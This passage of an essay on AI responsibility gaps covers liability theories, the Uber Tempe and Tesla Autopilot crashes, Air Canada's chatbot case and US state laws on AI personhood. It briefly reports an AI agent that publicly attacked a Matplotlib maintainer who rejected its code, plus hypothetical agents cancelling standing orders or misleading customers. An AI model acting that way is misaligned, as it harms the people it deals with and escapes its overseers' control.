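List describes two ways to build a moral agent. Engineers could program moral rules into the system, which would make it easier to check in advance that it will comply, but moral philosophers know that such rules are hard to write down. Engineers could instead train the system on examples of good decisions, as they do with systems that read chest X-rays. That might capture human judgement better, but it would be harder to verify that the system was reliable before anyone used it.

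Given these conditions, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for what the systems do. Either arrangement may need assets, guarantees or insurance to cover fines and compensation. Where building a moral agent isn't realistic, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm the system does even if they were not at fault. The food industry already works under such rules. The proposal aims to stop companies from handing risky decisions to AI systems and then pleading that "the algorithm did it". List also denies that a manufacturer escapes responsibility merely because it couldn't predict what its machine would do. That unpredictability was central to Matthias's argument for a gap.

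The proposal could still let developers escape responsibility. Strict liability leaves the cost with the owner or operator. If a company could avoid it by convincing a regulator that its system was a moral agent, the company would have a commercial reason to exaggerate the system's moral abilities. List does say that designers and owners bear some responsibility for their part in what a system does. Unless regulators made that a condition of the licence, companies could easily use a system certified as a moral agent as a scapegoat.

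### Da Silva's objections

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Michael Da Silva rejects both the demand for moral AI and the strict liability that List offers as a substitute.

On this view, requiring AI to be moral would keep useful systems off the market for lacking an ability they don't need. Even the best hospitals injure and misdiagnose many patients. If a diagnostic system made fewer mistakes than doctors, patients would be worse off without it, whether or not it could tell right from wrong. Regulators could check its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous. List's rule would allow such a system if someone else accepted liability for it, so the dispute is mostly about whether that liability is fair.

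Da Silva thinks it is unfair to hold the developer, owner or user strictly liable for harm an AI system causes. The argument for a responsibility gap rests on the premise that they are not fully responsible for the harm. If that is true, making one of them bear all the liability burdens that party more than it deserves, just so that someone is liable. List agrees that we shouldn't hold a hurricane responsible merely to fill a gap, and Da Silva applies similar reasoning to people. The unfairness also grows with the harm, and Da Silva knows of no strict liability for anything on the scale of a mistaken military strike by an AI system.

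This would be a strong objection to imprisoning a careful developer, but it is weaker against making the developer pay. A duty to pay doesn't imply blame, and a company that profits from a risky product can insure against the harm and include the cost in its price. Strict liability already covers some very large accidents. In many countries, the operator of a nuclear power plant must pay for an accident without proof of fault, usually up to a limit.

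Da Silva also asks who should be liable. Some members of a company have authority over it, and in cases of strict corporate liability someone agreed to take on the legal responsibility. Nobody has quite the same relation to a medical AI system that keeps learning after its sale, because its programmers have lost contact with it and the hospital may not notice every change. The law could require someone to accept liability in return for permission to create the system. Da Silva argues that the most plausible version of this would hold the developing company responsible for its products, which is ordinary corporate responsibility and needs no special theory of AI agents.

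That reply matters to the question of who escapes blame, because it means the corporate precedent can apply to AI companies directly, without anyone first deciding whether their systems are agents. The claim that programmers lose contact with a system is also less true of the many current systems that run on their developers' servers, where the developers can monitor and change them.

For medicine, Da Silva prefers a no-fault insurance scheme, which would compensate injured patients without making anyone liable for harms they weren't morally responsible for. The scheme wouldn't give patients an explanation, though, and it would give developers little reason to prevent further injuries unless those with worse safety records had to pay more into it.

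### Whether blaming companies has protected people

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Manuel Velasquez denies that companies are moral agents. The dispute matters in practice because people satisfied with blaming the company may never look for the individuals who did wrong, a worry similar to Nissenbaum's about computers.

Velasquez argues that a central argument for corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A choir can be loud even if no singer in it is, but the singers still make all the noise. Similarly, the three judges' votes produced the court's verdict, even though it went against every judge's opinion. Velasquez also accuses defenders of corporate agency of misunderstanding "as-if" intentionality. We can talk as if a thermostat wanted the room to be warmer without believing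 that it wants anything, and the same may be true when we talk about what a company wants.

A supporter of stance-based accountability could accept that last point, but would still have to deal with the worry that individuals escape.

The usual reply is that a company and its members can be responsible at the same time, like the two saboteurs at the cold store. Cowton (2010) discusses a version of this reply in *The moral status of the corporation*. In this version, from the philosopher Steven Sverdlik, we can hold a group responsible as something distinct from its members without settling whether the members are also responsible.

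But Cowton thinks that blaming an organisation can only be a starting point. He uses the University of Huddersfield, where he held a senior position, as an example. If the university did something wrong, it would be unfair to blame Cowton without finding out what he knew, what his duties were and whether he had tried to prevent it. Someone has to answer these questions for each person before finally assigning blame. Once they have, Cowton sees little need for a separate idea of corporate blame.

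In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined roughly 300 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which US federal prosecutors held off on charging companies that promised to pay penalties or reform. Prosecutors charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of these cases, and most of those charged were not top executives.

These figures are what we would expect if blaming companies protected individuals, but they don't prove it. Some of the companies may have broken the law without any one employee knowing enough to be guilty, the kind of case that worries List and Pettit. We also don't know how many people prosecutors would have charged if they couldn't have charged companies. A company under threat of prosecution has a reason to hand over emails and name employees, so without that threat fewer employees might have been convicted. But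 senior executives have a say in these agreements, and they may well prefer settling with the shareholders' money to seeing a colleague go to prison.

The US Department of Justice tried to change this in September 2015. In a memo, Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to give a company no credit for cooperating unless it identified every individual involved in the misconduct and handed over the relevant facts about them. In 2018 Rod Rosenstein, a later deputy attorney general, relaxed the policy so that companies under criminal investigation had to identify only those who were substantially involved. Lisa Monaco, who held the post after him, restored the wider requirement in 2021.

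A change in British law shows how corporate liability can both fill responsibility gaps and shift blame away from people. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty of an offence if a gross failure in how it organised its activities caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. Prosecutors no longer have to find one guilty individual first, as they did after the ferry disaster. But the Act also bars them from charging individuals with helping the company commit this offence, though they can still charge a manager with manslaughter in the manager's own right.

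So whether individuals escape blame depends partly on what a company must do once it is held responsible. A rule like the one in the Yates memo could apply to AI. Under such a rule, a wholesaler that blamed its AI agent for the growers' losses would get no leniency until it handed over the agent's instructions and logs and named the people who wrote and approved those instructions.

### Assets, members and officers

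AI systems might be too different from companies for the precedent to apply, even if blaming companies had never let an individual escape blame. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that AI systems lack a company's freedom to choose. Suppose someone secretly manipulates a man's mind so that he can conceive only of harming a particular victim. He acts on his own desires, but he isn't responsible, because someone else gave him those desires. Courtenage thinks machines are similar, since their designers determine the beliefs and desires behind their choices. Founders design companies too, but a company makes its choices through human members, who can choose freely.

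If this is right, the obvious person to blame for a machine's act is its designer, who is in the manipulator's position. The comparison fits the flower agent's main goal, because people gave it that goal in its instructions. It fits less well with the agent's habit of treating standing orders as free to cancel, which nobody intended. Courtenage concedes that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its design were sufficiently abstract and high-level.

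Courtenage doesn't rule out holding machines responsible just because they lack feelings. Companies can't suffer either, but we fine and boycott them, so Sparrow's requirement that punishment involve suffering seems too strict. But a company contains people who do feel the fine. Shareholders lose money and managers may lose bonuses. This is also why some critics consider corporate punishment unjust. If the ferry company had been fined heavily, for example, deckhands and office staff could have lost their jobs.

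Punishing a company can hurt innocent members, such as a deckhand. An AI agent has no members, so shutting down the flower agent would be fairer in that respect. But it would put pressure only on the wholesaler, which would have to replace the agent.

A company can also pay compensation out of its own assets. Pettit describes two legal rules that keep those assets separate from its owners' property. Entity shielding stops an owner's personal creditors from seizing the company's assets, and limited liability means the company's creditors generally can't pursue the owners for more than they invested. The corporate precedent thus includes deliberate protection for some of the people behind the company, which legislators accept because it encourages investment. A deployed AI agent normally has no assets, so unless the law gave it some, any money for its victims would have to come from its deployer,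 its developer or an insurer.

Finally, a company has officers who can change what it does. The ferry company's managers could have fitted the warning lights, and a fine would have come out of a budget that they or their colleagues controlled. An AI agent's conduct is changed by people outside it. Its developer can retrain it, and its deployer can rewrite its instructions or require approval for certain actions. In the growers' case, the wholesaler could add a line to the instructions telling the agent to give growers a week's notice. Punishing the agent gives these people a reason to make such changes only if they also bear some of the penalty.

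## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an autonomous car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Uber wrote the software, owned the test cars and employed the people who supervised them, so almost everyone who could change how the cars behaved worked for one company.

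### What the car detected

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and does not assign fault or blame. Its investigators used Uber's data to reconstruct what the system did in the last few seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

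| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her about 350 feet ahead, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then vehicle and unknown object by turns | Assumed she was stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary, then moving along the next lane |
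| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no known direction, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to watch for such people.

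Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Whenever avoiding a crash needed very hard braking, the system waited while it checked the danger or the driver took over. It didn't warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if that would avoid the crash completely. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

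The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. The companies thought the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on and the sensors working perfectly. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

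Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that came with the system, but its data showed no use at that point. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was instead looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

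### What Uber left to the safety driver

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor safety practices had contributed to it.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phone use. They fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had driven the route 73 times.

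People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as a machine becomes more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. The board concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in an added statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

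On these findings, there was no responsibility gap in Tempe. Matthias's lift manufacturer could argue that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, but Uber's engineers had chosen the braking delay. The company also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks and that some of its drivers used their phones.

### One conviction

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, sent it back with a letter in which she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk 2019). She recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night. The board published its final report eight months later.

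Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

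Uber did face some consequences. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. It is hard to say whether a criminal case against the company would have succeeded, since poor safety practices are not always a crime. But only the employee in the car was convicted, and that outcome did not depend on anyone blaming the AI.

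### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame falls on people in Vasquez's position. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, software and operators, while responsibility stays with the nearest operator. This can happen without anyone intending it.

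One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep it flying. The pilots should have lowered the nose, but one of them raised it.

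The plane's design made the mistake harder to correct. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbus planes, where they spent more time monitoring than flying by hand.

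French investigators described several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the plane gave them, but American news reports focused on the pilots. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish also points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

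For this reason Elish considers a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat. The way people design, certify and report on the system makes the technology look faultless and the human look like the faulty part. This is nearly the reverse of what Nissenbaum feared, since neither the computer nor its makers get the blame.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians who ran it couldn't tell that anything was wrong. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, but the manufacturer still faced many lawsuits, perhaps because months of investigation had traced the fault to the company before the accidents became widely known.

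In Tempe, blame shifted to the backup driver faster. According to Elish, the first headlines described a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian. Coverage began to focus on Vasquez after footage showed her looking down. Within days, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that "the Uber would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the backup driver were possible. "The Uber" could mean the car or the company, and listeners could easily think the remark cleared both.

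But Vasquez isn't a perfect example of a moral crumple zone. Elish wrote before the board's final report, when it was less clear whether Vasquez had been looking at the system's touchscreen or her phone. The Air France pilots were trying to save the plane with misleading information, whereas Vasquez could have braked at any time. If the board is right about the phone, she deserved a good deal of blame. The employee in the flower case, whose screen showed every order as filled, is a clearer example. Elish's idea still helps explain why prosecutors treated Vasquez's lapse as a complete account of the crash, even though Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly and had rarely checked how its drivers were doing it.

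### What blaming the car would have changed

The intentional stance explains part of what the car did. It didn't slow down for Herzberg at first because it took her for something standing still or moving along the next lane. But in the last second before the alarm, the system had detected an imminent collision and still didn't brake. Engineers had programmed a delay, which explains this much better than any belief or goal of the car's.

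So even someone who accepts stance-based accountability would have a weak case against this car. Sparrow's aircraft killed prisoners for a bad reason, whereas the Uber car misidentified what was in front of it. We might call a human driver careless for the same mistake, but a driver would have a good excuse for not braking if someone else had disabled the brakes for a second.

If people had blamed the car anyway, that should not have relieved Vasquez of blame. Uber paid her to watch the road because the software might fail. A lifeguard who was watching television when someone drowned can't use the swimmer's weakness as an excuse. A judge might have given Vasquez a lighter sentence after hearing how badly the car performed, but mainly because its performance reflected other people's decisions at Uber.

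It should not have relieved Uber either. The main complaints against the car are that it discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, did not account for jaywalkers, waited a second before acting and did not brake when braking would only reduce the force of a collision. Each of these came from a design decision, and Uber had reversed all of them by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in each car and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time. Uber made these changes without anyone having to punish the car, and in its simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

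Public anger at the car might still have helped Uber if the company had persuaded people that a learning machine had made an unforeseeable choice. Experiments on drivers and automated cars can test how often people accept such excuses. But blaming the car could not have helped Uber in the criminal case, because prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company. If it had reduced anyone's share of the blame there, it would have been Vasquez's.

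### A jury that blamed both the driver and the company

In a similar crash in Florida, the manufacturer did not escape responsibility. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

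Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate victims. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

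Law360 put the whole award at $329 million. About $129 million of it was compensation rather than punitive damages, and Tesla owed only its 33% share of that. When compensation is divided this way, blaming an AI could hurt victims. If the jurors had been able to assign 10% of the fault to Autopilot itself, about $13 million of the compensation would have been owed by software that owns nothing, unless the law made Tesla pay that share too.

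The jurors thought the driver was mainly at fault but still imposed heavy punitive damages on Tesla, so one party's blame did not cancel the other's. Critics object to the punitive damages in particular. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

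The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where it was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The contrast with Tempe is partly between civil and criminal law. A civil jury needs less proof than a criminal one. Because Uber settled, no jury considered its part in Herzberg's death. Federal law would also have kept the safety board's report out of a trial for damages.

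### Traffic notices for driverless cars

A driverless car has no human operator to blame when it breaks a traffic law. Under a California rule in force since July 2026, police who find such a violation send a notice to the car's manufacturer. They don't have to decide whether the car is an agent or whether anyone at the company was careless. This is a simple form of attribution, which means legally treating one party's act as another's, as when an employer is held responsible for an employee's driving.

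A notice is much milder than a conviction or a $243 million judgment, and its effect will depend on what regulators do with it. It has one advantage over California's older requirement that companies report each year how often their self-driving systems disengaged. The safety board noted critics' concern that a developer could improve those figures by making its system slower to disengage, even if that made the car more dangerous. A company can't reduce the number of violations that police see that way.

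The rule is for driverless cars, however. If a car had a safety driver, as the one in Tempe did, the police could still cite that person.

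## Air Canada's chatbot and laws against blaming the AI

A company can also disown its software openly. Air Canada did something close to this in a dispute over less than C$900.

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the reply linked to another page of the site that said the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for the lower fare within a week.

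An Air Canada employee later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still didn't pay, so Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline's argument amounted to saying its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". People often misattribute those words to the airline. According to Rivers, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Taken literally, that argument would also cover wrong advice from a human in a call centre.

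Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

### Ordinary negligence was enough

There was no responsibility gap here. Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. None of this requires deciding what a chatbot is. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another or check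 one against the other.

Blaming the chatbot would not have helped Moffatt. It had no money, and Air Canada never explained why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or even what kind of program it was. It may have been a simple script, since the conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If so, somebody wrote or approved the sentence that misled Moffatt, and the intentional stance adds little. Only Air Canada could have gained from blaming the chatbot, and the tribunal held the airline liable anyway.

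The decision doesn't bind other courts. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It was also an easy case. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that Moffatt had a distinct loss with a simple cause, and a tribunal able to hear the claim. A patient harmed by several AI systems from different companies might have none of these advantages.

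The ruling also depended on the airline's carelessness. If the airline had tested a modern chatbot on a million fare questions without finding an error, and Moffatt had then received the first wrong answer, a negligence claim might well have failed. The airline would also have had a better reason to say that only the chatbot was at fault.

### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes a wrong that resembles what Air Canada attempted. People launder their agency when they get a technology, a process or someone else to bring about a result, and this stops others from demanding an explanation from them. They mix their own decisions with the workings of something that looks neutral, much as money launderers mix illegal cash with the income of an honest business.

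Their first example involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people who she knows will abolish it, and when the colleagues complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision. On the paper's definition, a person or organisation launders its agency if:

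1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, plays a causal part in that area.
3. It states or implies that this other thing has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how much it contributed to the result itself.
5. It therefore fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

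The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed an ordinary committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would have to account only for appointing it, even if she could guess how it would vote.

Air Canada meets most of these conditions. It was responsible for its website, it had the chatbot answer customers there, which implied that the answers were reliable, and it never accounted for the wrong answer. The fourth condition is doubtful because neither Moffatt nor Rivers lost sight of the airline's part, which makes this a failed attempt at laundering.

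Houston's school district got further than Air Canada in shifting responsibility to software. From 2012 it used software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. The software was proprietary, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district refused to correct individual mistakes because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores. A federal court agreed with the teachers that this violated their right to due process.

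Nobody in Houston thought the software had goals of its own, and the members of the university committee obviously did have goals. Laundering worked in both cases, so it doesn't depend on a mistake about what kind of thing is being blamed. Rubel and his co-authors think it unreasonable to resent a machine, but none of their five conditions for laundering depends on that view. If AI systems are agents, companies can still launder decisions through them, as the head of department did through her colleagues.

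The paper also gives a reason to be suspicious when a company says there is a responsibility gap. One of Matthias's examples is a toy that learns its way around a home and injures a child. If the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, then said nobody could anticipate what a learning machine would do, Rubel and colleagues would call that defense laundering. They leave open whether real gaps exist. To find out whether there is one in this case, an investigator has to look at the decisions to build, test and sell the toy as well as the movement that injured the child.

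Adam Schiavi, a critical care doctor and bioethicist, makes a similar complaint about current agents in the March 2026 Undark essay *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Schiavi calls the problem "responsibility laundering" and fears that granting AI systems legal personhood would make it official. In the essay's main example, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a personal attack. Its owner later wrote anonymously to Shambaugh that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

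Staying anonymous protected that owner from public blame, and would have done so whether or not anyone blamed the agent. Schiavi's remedy would end this anonymity by having a publicly named person approve set limits on what each agent may do and answer for the agent even when it exceeded them. That person could stop the agent at any time, and records would connect its actions to the person who authorised it.

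A named person could easily become a moral crumple zone if a company gave the job to a junior employee. Schiavi says the person must have real authority, but the power to stop a machine may not be enough. Rafaela Vasquez could have braked at any moment in Tempe, but she had no say in Uber's decision to remove the second crew member.

### A second culprit or a substitute

Rivers could dismiss Air Canada's argument by calling the chatbot a part of the website. Someone who accepts stance-based accountability can't always rely on that description. A more capable chatbot told to increase bookings might give a grieving customer false hope of a refund because it has learned that this closes the sale. On the stance-based view, people may hold that chatbot to account.

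The airline would still owe the money. It might have been careless in writing those instructions or failing to check their effects, or the law might attribute the chatbot's conduct to it, as it does an employee's. A call-centre worker has a mind and can deserve blame, but that doesn't excuse the airline from paying. Defenders of the stance-based view can therefore say that Air Canada was wrong to assume that if the chatbot was responsible, the airline was not.

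However, employers generally aren't liable for what employees do outside the scope of their work. A company could agree that its chatbot is an agent, much like an employee, and then argue that it had exceeded its role. The company couldn't argue this about a page of its website. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a law firm expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct, which is where this argument would come up. So the stance-based view doesn't justify Air Canada's defence, but it could suggest a better one, unless the law made companies responsible for AI agents that exceed their instructions.

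In later cases, companies have mostly used arguments that don't require treating the chatbot as a culprit, such as arguments about the legal status of its words or the conduct of the user. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot for months. The company told a Florida court that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive, and that Character.AI was a service and so outside product liability law. According to Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, the judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. OpenAI, facing a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old boy, also invoked free speech, and argued that it offered ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had got around its safeguards.

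### California's ban on one defence

California has nevertheless banned the defence that Air Canada seemed to be making. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

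California legislators acted against the defence of blaming an AI system before any defendant was known to have succeeded with it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), which cites Air Canada's attempt. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system's part in an accident. The final text addresses this objection by preserving every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

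The ban is therefore narrow, and the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. If the growers sued the wholesaler for negligence in California, the wholesaler couldn't plead that the agent had acted on its own, but it could show that thousands of trial purchases had given no warning of the cancellations. If the court agreed that nobody could have foreseen them, the negligence claim would probably fail. AB 316 stops a company from blaming the AI in court, but it doesn't help victims of unforeseeable harm. If their standing orders were binding, the growers might do better suing for breach of contract, because they wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

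Utah has a similar rule for consumer protection. Under the Utah Code, a business that breaks a law enforced by the state's consumer protection division can't defend itself by showing that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. Whether the business is liable for something it couldn't foresee depends on which law it broke.

### Denying AI legal personhood

Other states have tried to prevent the problem by declaring that an AI system can't be a legal person. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its statutes.

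Some of these laws have little to do with accidents. Utah's law, *Legal personhood restricted* (2026), also denies personhood to bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. A Washington legislator introduced a bill with the same list three months after voters in one city gave a river legal rights. But the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, which passed the state's House 94 to 2, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A Kentucky proposal from September 2026 would prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

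A ban on AI personhood doesn't by itself make anybody pay, and Moffatt won against Air Canada without one. The ban prevents a court from treating the flower agent as a defendant, which no court was likely to do, but it doesn't settle whether the wholesaler or the developer is liable for an unforeseeable loss.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by specifying who is responsible. It would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable and make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any direct or indirect harm the system causes. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects, and a company couldn't excuse itself merely by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". The bill's sponsor, quoted by News From The States, wants courts to say that the human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

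Read literally, the clause on owners and users covers harms that nobody could have foreseen. But the next section of the bill says that failing to guard against "foreseeable risk" may be negligence, which would be unnecessary if owners were always liable. The drafters seem to have considered unforeseeable harms, because they defined "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviour that nobody specifically programmed. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) notes that the bill never uses the term apart from defining it.

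The words "owner or user" are another problem. The bill defines an owner broadly, to include companies that create, deploy or operate a system, but it doesn't define a user or say how owners and users should share responsibility. The wholesaler's employee, who supervised the agent, might count as a user, and so might a customer who asks an airline's chatbot a question. Companies could then use a law meant to stop them from blaming AI to blame these people instead. As of April 2026, the bill was still in a House committee, according to the Ohio House's record.

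Missouri's similar bill, SB 1012, would also have held the owner or user responsible for harm. The technology industry group NetChoice called the bill's liability rules untenable in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026). The bill didn't pass in the 2026 session.

Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing them as the science of AI minds develops. A defender of stance-based accountability has a different objection, that the Ohio and Missouri bills declare AI systems "nonsentient" when accountability on this view doesn't depend on sentience. The better reason to deny AI systems personhood is that a defendant without assets may distract a court from those who can pay.

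A New Jersey bill, A5607, deals more clearly with unforeseeable harm and doesn't need a theory of personhood. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that it would treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in November 2026. It wouldn't help the growers, because they weren't users of the agent that dropped them.

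### Europe's rules for defective software

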